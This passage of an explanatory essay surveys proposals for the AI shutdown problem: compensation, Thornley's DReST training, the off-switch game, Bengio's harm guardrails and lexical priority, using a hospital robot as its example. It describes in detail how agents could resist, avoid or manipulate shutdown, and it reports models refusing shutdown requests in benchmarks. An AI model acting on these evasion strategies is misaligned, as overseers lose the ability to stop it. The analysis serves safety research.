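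The obvious repair is to compensate the robot for what it could still have earned, given everything it knew when the alarm sounded. Once it has found the door locked, that amount is 0, so setting off the alarm gains it nothing. But if the robot sets off the alarm at every locked door, it never makes a trip with a locked door and no alarm, so there is nothing to average. Armstrong warns that the formula then divides zero by zero. He recommends using an event whose probability stays fixed, such as a quantum measurement. That avoids the problem in theory, but an alarm that protects a child has to depend on what happens in the corridor, and the robot can affect that.

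The calculation must therefore estimate what would have happened if the alarm hadn't sounded. Soares and colleagues suggest that this kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but they leave it for later work. Holtman's design takes a similar approach, with the agent computing the balance when the button is pressed.

Compensation also has to match the robot's own expectations. If the robot expects a reward of 10 for continuing and the engineers give it 8 for stopping, it still has 2 points to gain by avoiding the alarm, even if 8 is the better estimate. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the calculation must therefore use the agent's own model of the world, including its mistakes. Engineers could read these expectations from a planner, which computes them explicitly, but a trained policy may not contain such a number.

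Even an exact correction may not last in a system that can change itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction, and suggest that cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new goal would make the correction more stable. A compensated robot similarly has no incentive to keep its stopping mechanism working.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

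Compensation makes stopping and continuing equally good for the system. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a different way to reach shutdown indifference, based on a theorem about agents that prefer one of these outcomes to the other. As Thorstad sets out the theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. If it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably act to prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will act to cause one.

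The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't care about shifts in probability between outcomes it finds equally good.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It doesn't mind, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

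Thorstad disputes the last condition with the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks. An agent that respects people's wishes could likewise object to tampering after somebody has asked it to stop. The request would also be evidence that continuing is dangerous. So the theorem, like the coffee argument, applies less strongly to such an agent than to a robot that cares only about deliveries.

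Thornley's proposal avoids the theorem by giving the agent no preference between stopping and going on. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains that this is different from finding them equally good. The robot should prefer a fast delivery to a slow one, but it shouldn't give up anything to exchange either for a shutdown. If it found the shutdown exactly as good as each delivery, it would have to find the two deliveries equally good as well. Its preferences must therefore be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor rates them equal. Utility indifference avoids this incompleteness by changing the value of the shutdown, which is worth 10 after the usual route and 9 after the slow one.

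In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a complete run, ending in shutdown. Such an agent has preferences between many runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. The paper defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

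Thornley and colleagues argue that such an agent wouldn't also choose at random whether to resist being switched off, because in the real world it chooses between actions with uncertain results, and resisting shutdown usually uses up time or resources. They compare an agent that uses time or resources to change the odds to a person who freely decides to settle a choice by tossing a coin, and then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour from capable agents, though they call the detailed argument "somewhat speculative".

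Suppose the hospital robot gets no bonus or compensation for stopping. If an alarm ends the run, both of its routes earn 0. If no alarm sounds, the usual route earns 10 and the route with broken sensors earns 9. The usual route earns at least as much at each run length, so the argument implies that the robot takes it. An ordinary reward maximiser would take the route with broken sensors, because it earns 8.1 on average and the usual route earns 5.

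### Rewarding a mixture of short and long runs

Ordinary training would teach the robot to choose whichever run length earns more. Thornley and colleagues instead use a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through a series of short runs, called mini-episodes, in the same environment, and it can't tell where it is in the series. When it collects a coin worth c in mini-episode i, it receives:

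reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length in the series. k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length.

Suppose the hospital robot's shift ends after one delivery, worth 10, unless it presses a button that extends the shift to three deliveries, worth 30. There are two lengths, so k is 2, and m is 10 for a short shift and 30 for a long one. Completing every available delivery therefore earns 10/10 or 30/30 before the discount, which is 1 in both cases. With λ at 0.9, a robot that has extended every shift so far faces these rewards:

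| Mini-episode | Times extended so far | Reward for extending again | Reward for a short shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.85 | 1.17 |

Extending all four shifts earns 3.70. Deciding whether to extend each shift by tossing a fair coin earns about 4.01 on average. Strict alternation would earn 4.11, but the robot can't alternate when every mini-episode looks the same to it. Working less also lowers its reward, since skipping one delivery in a long shift reduces c/m from 1 to 0.67. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy under DReST chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at that length.

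They measure these two habits separately. Writing P(l) for the probability that a run has length l:

- Usefulness = the sum over l of P(l) × (expected coins collected at length l ÷ the most any policy could collect at length l)
- Neutrality = −(the sum over l of P(l) × log₂ P(l))

Neutrality measures how random the agent's choice of length is, and equals the entropy of that choice. With two possible lengths, it ranges from 0, if the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, if it chooses each half the time. An 80–20 split scores 0.72. A robot that completes every available delivery has a Usefulness of 1, whether it always extends its shift or does so half the time.

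DReST tolerates far more error than compensation does. Engineers may not know m, so Thornley and colleagues left it out in one experiment and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to roughly an 89–11 split, for every value from 0.1 to 10. They argue that even that split would be enough, because accepting a loss to bias an already biased coin flip would be just as self-defeating.

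### Results in gridworlds and language models

Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents in small grids with coins and a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, agents with an ordinary reward pressed the button nearly every time, while DReST agents pressed it about half the time. Neutrality averaged 0.20 for ordinary agents and 0.99 for DReST agents. Usefulness was 0.94 for ordinary agents and 0.90 for DReST agents. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

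Those agents were tested in the grids they had trained on, so the results couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to new ones. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a variety of grids with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, then tested them on unfamiliar grids. DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on Neutrality, and the ordinary agents scored 0. More surprisingly, Cullen and colleagues report that DReST raised Usefulness by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C, though their rounded A2C averages, 0.742 and 0.635, give closer to 17%. The ordinary agents were more useful in the grids they had trained on, and the researchers suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely.

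The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice questions about short and long runs. Training lowered the probability Qwen gave to the long runs from 0.995 to 0.487. A harder test, using a kind of question the models had never trained on, then let them change the probability of shutdown. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each run length, much like the route with broken sensors.

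| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Questions where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is some evidence for the coin argument, since the models learned to choose lengths at random and then became less likely to give up score to change the odds. But at a probability of 0.30, a model that samples its answers would still interfere in nearly a third of these cases. Llama also learned something somewhat different, becoming less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so raised its score at every run length. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, DReST cut the rate of influencing a human overseer from 91% to 47%. All of these experiments used written questions, and controlling an agent over a long task is much harder.

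### The work that a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad objects that an agent may need a longer run to do more good. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying their taxes, they will be richer if they don't pay. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly does its best at each run length but ignores that it can change the length.

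His example is a grid in which a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and has time to collect both coins. A neutral agent does this only half the time, and otherwise collects what it can in two steps. Both agents have a Usefulness of 1. Adding coins to the longer run can make the neutral agent's loss arbitrarily large without lowering its Usefulness. In the hospital example, a robot that always extends its shift earns 30, while the neutral robot averages 20.

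Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture usefulness in the ordinary sense, so the 11% and 18% gains don't answer Thorstad. Thornley and colleagues chose the measure deliberately, because counting total coins would have given the highest score to agents that always choose the longer run, and they worry that such agents will resist shutdown. They also argue that real decisions rarely offer a direct choice of run length, and that a neutral agent in the real world would work like an ordinary agent that is certain it can't affect when it stops.

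That is a fair reply for most of a delivery robot's decisions, such as which ward to visit first, but not for decisions where the robot has to give up some work to keep running. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral robot wouldn't spend ten minutes recharging just to lengthen its shift, so a person would have to plug it in.

Whether this loss is worth accepting depends partly on how often systems resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven recent models usually obeyed shutdown requests during computer tasks. However, none complied in every scenario, and one refused or carried on in 11.7% of cases on one benchmark.

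POST also doesn't make the robot wait for a child. If the shift ends at the same time either way, the robot prefers to drive on, because waiting two minutes lowers its reward. Designers would need to give the robot an aversion to harm or compensate it separately for pausing. Thornley also says that if the button only requests a shutdown, designers must first train the agent to comply. His proposal is meant to keep an agent from resisting shutdown, so designers have to give it a reason to stop some other way.

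### Whether the gaps in its preferences stay open

A capable agent may also behave as though it had filled the gaps in its preferences. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* calls this "trammelling" and describes how it could happen. Suppose that, out of 100 trips, the hospital robot makes 20 fast deliveries and 40 slow ones, and nurses shut it down on the other 40. It prefers fast deliveries to slow ones but has no preference between a shutdown and either kind of delivery. It could cause a shutdown on 20 of the slow trips and prevent one on 20 of the trips that nurses would have ended, making fast deliveries on those instead. There would still be 40 shutdowns, but 40 deliveries would be fast and only 20 slow.

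The robot has improved its results without changing how often it shuts down. But the nurses have lost control over half the shutdowns they wanted, and the robot has stopped on 20 trips when nobody asked it to.

Thornley replied that trammelling can fill gaps in an agent's preferences but can't reverse a preference it already has. He would therefore train the agent to follow a rule called Timestep Dominance, under which it prefers one option to another if the first has a higher expected utility no matter when the shutdown comes. Suppose that leaving the button alone earns 1 point in the first step and 2 in the second, while blocking it earns 0 and then 2. Leaving the button alone earns a total of 1 instead of 0 if the shutdown comes after the first step, and 3 instead of 2 if it comes after the second. The agent therefore leaves the button alone, even though blocking it would make a second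 step more likely.

The rule prevents resistance if resisting lowers the expected reward at some run length and doesn't raise it at any other. Thornley expects this to hold because resisting uses up resources. He called his reply new thinking and said he was "not yet confident" that he had it right. One commenter worried that the rule would forbid any early sacrifice for a later gain, such as walking to a shop. Thornley answered that the rule doesn't apply when one option is better if shutdown comes early and the other is better if it comes late, and that he was still looking for principles to cover those cases.

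The robot's exchange of trips seems to be one of them. Suppose a fast delivery is worth 10 and a slow one 9, and all trips without a shutdown last equally long. The exchange raises the average value of those trips from 9.33 to 9.67. Even if it also takes 0.1 points off every trip, uninterrupted trips are still worth more on average and only interrupted ones are worth less, so Timestep Dominance doesn't rule it out. As with the locked ward door, the robot gains by choosing which trips end in a shutdown.

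## Making the system unsure, so that it defers or holds back

Stuart Russell proposes a robot that treats a press of its off button as information, whereas a compensated robot is simply stopped by it. The robot's goal is to do what people want, but it doesn't know exactly what that is, so it uses their behaviour as evidence. If a nurse who knows the ward reaches for the button, the robot's plan was probably a bad one by the robot's own standard, which gives the robot its own reason to let the nurse press it.

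### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a game between a robot and a human. Russell was one of the authors. The robot has a plan and moves first. It can do one of three things:

- carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human
- announce the plan and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off
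- switch itself off

The plan is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each value of U is. The robot's score equals the value the human gets.

Suppose a drip stand blocks the hospital robot's corridor, and the robot plans to push it aside. The robot estimates a 90% chance that nobody is using the stand, in which case pushing it is worth 10, and a 10% chance that a tube runs from the stand to a patient behind a curtain, in which case pushing it is worth −100. The nurse knows whether the stand is in use.

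- Push the stand: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.
- Switch off: 0.
- Wait for the nurse: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Waiting is best because the nurse rules out the bad outcome and keeps the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way. The advantage of waiting over the next-best move is the smaller of two amounts:

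Δ = min(P(U > 0) × average gain when U > 0, P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0)

In the example, waiting adds 9 compared with switching off and 10 compared with pushing, so Δ is 9.

Uncertainty alone wouldn't produce this result. A robot that can't learn anything more about U can treat U as equal to its average, −1, and behave the same way. The nurse's decision also has to depend on U. If the nurse switched robots off at random half the time, waiting would be worth −0.5, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to a lightning strike and note that it leads back to the indifference results of Soares and colleagues.

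### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the nurse makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether or not a patient is attached to the stand, and the robot is more confident, putting the chance of a patient at 1%. Pushing is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. Waiting is worth 9.9 × (1 − e) − 1 × e, or 9.9 − 10.9e. The robot therefore waits only if e is below about 9%.

| Robot's estimate that a patient is attached | Value of pushing | Value of waiting for a faultless nurse | Robot waits while the nurse's error rate is below | Above that rate, the robot |
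|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 9 | 47% | switches itself off |
| 1% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 9.2% | pushes the stand |
| 0.1% | 9.89 | 9.99 | 1.0% | pushes the stand |

The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it tolerates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty defers only to a human who never errs. They consider this acceptable in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

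For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, they derive a formula for the advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance, which measures how unsure the robot is. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. E[π′] measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the plan rises as the plan gets better. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choices carry information, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

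Designers can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

The game also leaves out much of what a halting reward is for. When a competent human is available, waiting is always at least as good as switching off, so the robot has no incentive to switch itself off. This removes the fault of an oversized bonus, but it means the game explains why a robot would let somebody stop it, not why it would stop for a child nobody else has noticed. If no nurse is near, the robot can only compare pushing with switching off. It stops at a 10% risk and pushes at 1%, as LeCun's planner would after averaging its penalties. Waiting also takes no time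 in the game, whereas a child running into a corridor may leave a second or less for anyone to answer.

### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human has all the information the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption, again with Russell among the authors. In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files from a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

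| | Code suits 1.0 | Code suits 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 refuses, because the code is worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 agrees, because it is worth 2, so the average result is 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running the 1.0 code without asking and asking only about the 2.0 code. So even an assistant that serves a perfectly rational person sometimes acts without asking.

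An assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer, because the person then knows at least as much as it does. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange limited messages, sometimes makes the assistant defer less. So showing a nurse part of the robot's camera feed might not make the robot easier to stop.

### Carey's sign error

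The robots in these games have correct beliefs about how their scores relate to what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens after a programming mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

In his game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe action is worth 1. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of games, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the system uses 2 + 52θ. This faulty system is still unsure of θ and still learns from the human's orders, but its formula values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so no order can make the safe action look better. In 5% of games, the system is faulty and θ is 1. The human then loses 50 points, which lowers the average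 by 2.5. The other games add at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever orders the human gives.

A shutdown button doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty system still expects at least 2 from going on. Carey then tries several repairs:

| Version of the game | What a faulty system does when θ is 1 | Best average the human can get |
|---|---|---|
| System decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Negative |
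| Programmers hard-code obedience to the button | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but a route avoids the button | Takes the route | Negative |
| Hard-coded, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a system without the fault | 0 |
| Hard-coded and compensated, avoiding the button loses a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| Hard-coded and compensated, avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids it | Negative |

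The last two rows use a simple form of compensation, which gives the system only the reward it expects once it has reached the button. A small gain from going another way, such as reusing the button's parts, is then enough to change the system's choice. Carey also considers keeping the system exactly indifferent, but its choice would then often be undefined.

In another of his examples, a bug defeats a safety check. A system follows orders for a trial period, and acts on its own afterwards only if it has predicted those orders accurately. If a bug makes it record a good action and a bad action as the same action, its predictions will be perfect and it will pass the check. It may then choose the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, that means permanently ignoring shutdown orders.

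Defenders of the off-switch game can answer that these systems aren't uncertain enough. A system that gave its own formula a 10% chance of having the wrong sign would obey the button in Carey's game, because the human there errs less than 1% of the time and a shutdown order would be strong evidence of a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. But programmers would have to anticipate every mistake that could matter, including the sign error and the confused actions, and a shutdown button is meant for mistakes nobody anticipated. Carey argues that reasoning over all the possibilities is intractable. He therefore wants a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system even when its beliefs and goals are wrong. He thinks a system that learns people's values could include such a module,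 provided the system has a slight incentive to keep it.

### Neth's objections and the replies

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) argues that deference can fail even without a programming error. The paper starts from an example in one of Russell's books, in which an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, booking is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and asking is worth only slightly more, 40.5 compared with 40.

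Rob may get the wrong answer, because the line is noisy or because Alice isn't honest about what she wants. If this happens with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. Rob would still be willing to hear her answer if it could then ignore it. At an error rate of 2%, it would listen and book the hotel whatever she said. Neth concludes that a reason to learn from people is weaker than a reason to obey them.

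A robot might not value new information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected result of a decision, but his proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that designers may want robots that give extra weight to the worst case, and that such robots sometimes avoid information because it could mislead them. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, and if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it does better to refuse free information.

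One reply is that a robot should sometimes overrule people, as the toddler's car shows. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues which found that, when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot acting on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders. Neth accepts that Rob's choice is rational given its beliefs, but argues that it looks reasonable to other people only if those beliefs are reasonable too. He adds that specifying good starting beliefs is presumably as hard as specifying a good reward, which the off-switch game was supposed to make unnecessary.

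Neth disputes another reply, that such failures will be rare. He argues that misleading signals are common and that one failure could be irreversible. In an example he borrows from Russell, a system too confident to ask first carries out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

The arithmetic supports the replies when the robot's beliefs are accurate. In the second hotel example, Alice loses at most 0.5 on average if Rob never asks. Higher stakes also give a robot with accurate beliefs more reason to stop. If pushing the drip stand had a 1% chance of an outcome worth −10,000, pushing would be worth −90.1 on average, and a robot that didn't trust the nurse would switch itself off. The serious danger is a robot that thinks this chance is one in a million when it is really 1%. So in practice, Neth's objection matters most in the cases Carey describes, where the robot's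 beliefs are wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human is the only source of information about U in their game. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats uncertainty as necessary for deference but also gives shutdown commands strict priority.

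### Blocking an action on the worst plausible estimate

Uncertainty can also stop a system when no human is watching. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a separate estimator calculates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

The paper explains the method with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the evidence, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If they average their estimates of the danger, the majority may outvote the member who is right. If they adopt the highest estimate, it can't be lower than the right one. Some theories fit the evidence poorly, however, so the guardrail considers only those that are still plausible:

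P(H = 1 | Z, τ*, x) ≤ the largest P(H = 1 | Z, τᵢ, x) for any i in I^α

- H is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't.
- Z is everything observed so far.
- x is the current situation together with the proposed action.
- τᵢ is theory number i about how the world produces the observations, and τ* is the true theory.
- I^α is the set of plausible theories. To find it, the estimator ranks all theories by their probability given Z. A theory is in the set if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and every theory ranked above it.

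The left side of the inequality is the true risk, which nobody knows, but the estimator can in principle compute the right side. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds at every step and for every action. Here P(τ*) is the probability the estimator gave the true theory before seeing any evidence.

Suppose the hospital robot's camera shows a shape beside the corridor, and the estimator has three theories:

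| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm if the robot drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A coat on a chair | 60% | 0% |
| An adult standing still | 32% | 2% |
| A child about to run out | 8% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is 4.6%, so a guardrail that used the average with a threshold of 10% would let the robot drive on. With α at 0.05, all three theories count as plausible and the largest estimate is 50%, so the guardrail blocks the action. With α at 0.1, the child theory is excluded because 8% is less than a tenth of the total. The largest remaining estimate is 2%, so the robot drives on.

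The bound leans towards caution because adding a theory to the set can raise the largest estimate but can't lower it. The guarantee also requires a very small α. If the true theory started with a probability of 1% and the designers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0005, so a theory with a probability of one in a thousand can still stop the robot. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent observations from a single unchanging source. It multiplies each theory's probability by its chance of harm and uses the theory with the largest product, which in this example is the one about the child. After enough observations, that theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true risk, but the proof doesn't show how many are enough.

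Both results assume that the estimator's set of theories includes the true one. If programmers leave it out, the guardrail can assign high confidence to a wrong estimate, much like the system with Carey's sign error.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten options. Each option is a random string of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden code of the same form. An option's average payoff is the number of places where it and the code both have a one, and random noise is added to each payoff. The agent learns about the code from its payoffs and favours the options that seem to pay best. But if any payoff exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The options that pay best are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 turns and also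 ends if the guardrail rejects every option.

Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail that used the true theory almost eliminated explosions when the threshold C was low enough. At a threshold of 10%, explosions were common, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns adds up to a 93% chance of exploding. Similarly, a delivery robot that accepts a 0.1% risk of hurting somebody in each of 1,000 corridors has a 63% chance of hurting somebody overall.

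The guardrail that used the average estimate had no explosions at low thresholds and many at high ones. The performance of the guardrail that used the worst plausible theory depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it performed about as well as the guardrail that used the average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The simpler rule was about as conservative as using a very low α.

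This experiment only weakly supports using the worst plausible theory in practice. The game has 1,024 equally likely codes, so 95% confidence would require an α below 0.00005, and at values that low the guardrail blocks nearly every action. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of options with a true 50% chance of exploding. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in a trained estimator.

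Caution may help prevent tampering with a harm recorder. While the recorder works properly, the evidence can't distinguish the theory that H means harm from the theory that H means recorded harm. A small enough α very probably keeps both in the plausible set. If the theory that H means harm counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, before false records make the wrong theory look better.

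### Where the harm estimator stands in 2026

Bengio now works on this at LawZero, an organisation he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In 2026, LawZero announced through PR Newswire that Canada and Germany had jointly committed up to $300 million.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate facts from claims, so "the ward is empty" becomes "a visitor said that the ward is empty". Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, which is meant to keep it from developing its own goals. Other code proposes answers or actions, and a guardrail uses the Predictor to check them.

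This guardrail now uses the Predictor's own probability of harm instead of looking for the worst plausible theory. It withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. Raising a risk from 1% to 2% adds 0.7, and raising it from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds 4.6. The guardrail can therefore react to a large relative increase in a risk that is still small. Designers allow for the Predictor's errors by choosing a cautious threshold.

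The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers raise the risk of harm too much even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same training error. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect both to be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the Predictor misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made each of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice.

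The theorem does little to protect the child in the corridor. A robot can injure a child through a single honest misjudgement, and the paper excludes harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety by what the evidence supports, so it can miss a danger that the data don't reveal. Finally, it assumes that withholding is safe, which is usually true for a chatbot but not for a robot blocking a fire exit. The paper says that a system that takes actions needs a cautious fallback.

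The paper reports no experiments and gives only requirements for some parts of the system. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

Better estimators will still make some mistakes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for language models that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the rules. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, and it doesn't apply to a robot choosing among a few speeds in a corridor.

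## Ranking a stop above everything else

A robot that weighs a child's safety against a delivery will accept some risk to the child if the delivery is valuable enough. LeCun's guardrails have this weakness, and so does an uncertain robot with no nurse nearby. Lexical priority avoids it by ranking one goal so strictly above another that no amount of the lower goal can outweigh the higher one. A designer can rank obeying a stop order above making deliveries, so that no number of deliveries makup for ignoring an order. Some researchers go further and make shutdown the system's main goal, so that the system works on its task only while it can't reach its off switch.

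### Obeying a stop order first

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his science fiction of the 1940s, are the best-known ranking of this kind. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Under the Second Law, a robot must obey orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it may protect itself only if doing so doesn't conflict with the first two.

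Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon work out the mathematics of a similar ranking for shutdown orders in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They want a robot that meets three conditions:

- If a person has ordered a shutdown, the robot never blocks it.
- If nobody has ordered a shutdown, the robot never causes one.
- The robot's preferences between tasks don't depend on its preference about shutting down, or the reverse, so an emergency stop has the same value whatever the robot is carrying.

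A standard result in decision theory shows that the third condition makes the robot's utility a sum of two numbers, one for whether it runs or shuts down and one for the task. If the values for running and shutting down are fixed, the robot can't meet the other two conditions, because the same option has the higher value whether or not anyone has ordered a stop.

The robot's preference must therefore depend on whether somebody has ordered a stop. Benavoli and colleagues add an amount γ whenever the robot does what the person wants:

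| | Robot keeps running | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has ordered a stop | task value + γ | task value |
| Somebody has ordered a stop | task value | task value + γ |

For this to work, γ has to exceed the largest difference the task could make. If each delivery is worth 10, γ must be more than 10 for one delivery and more than 10,000 for 1,000 deliveries, so no finite γ is large enough for every run. An infinite γ would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 9, and the robot could no longer tell a good delivery from a worse one.

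Benavoli and colleagues solve this by keeping the two numbers separate. The first is 1 if the robot does as the person wants and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the value of its tasks. The robot compares its options by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. So (1, 0) beats (0, 10,000), and (1, 10) beats (1, 9). This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words this way, by the first letter and then the next. Designers don't have to find the right size for a bonus, since any positive number in place of the 1 gives the same ranking.

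A robot might not learn this ranking from examples of people's choices. If the examples don't record whether anybody had ordered a stop, the robot learns to always prefer whichever option people chose more often, running or shutting down. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore build in the first number and let the robot learn only the second. They leave open how engineers should implement the ranking. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single score, which would bring back a large but finite γ.

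More seriously, the ranking covers what the robot does once it has an order, but not what it does to avoid getting one. Suppose the robot expects a nurse in the next corridor to stop it. If it goes that way and obeys her, it scores (1, 0). If it takes another corridor where nobody can give it an order, it scores (1, 10). The first numbers tie, so the second decides, and the robot avoids the nurse. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they have left out time, and that an agent may accept a loss now so that it can manipulate the button later. Designers would have to rank not interfering with orders as high as obeying them, or combine the ranking with some form of compensation.

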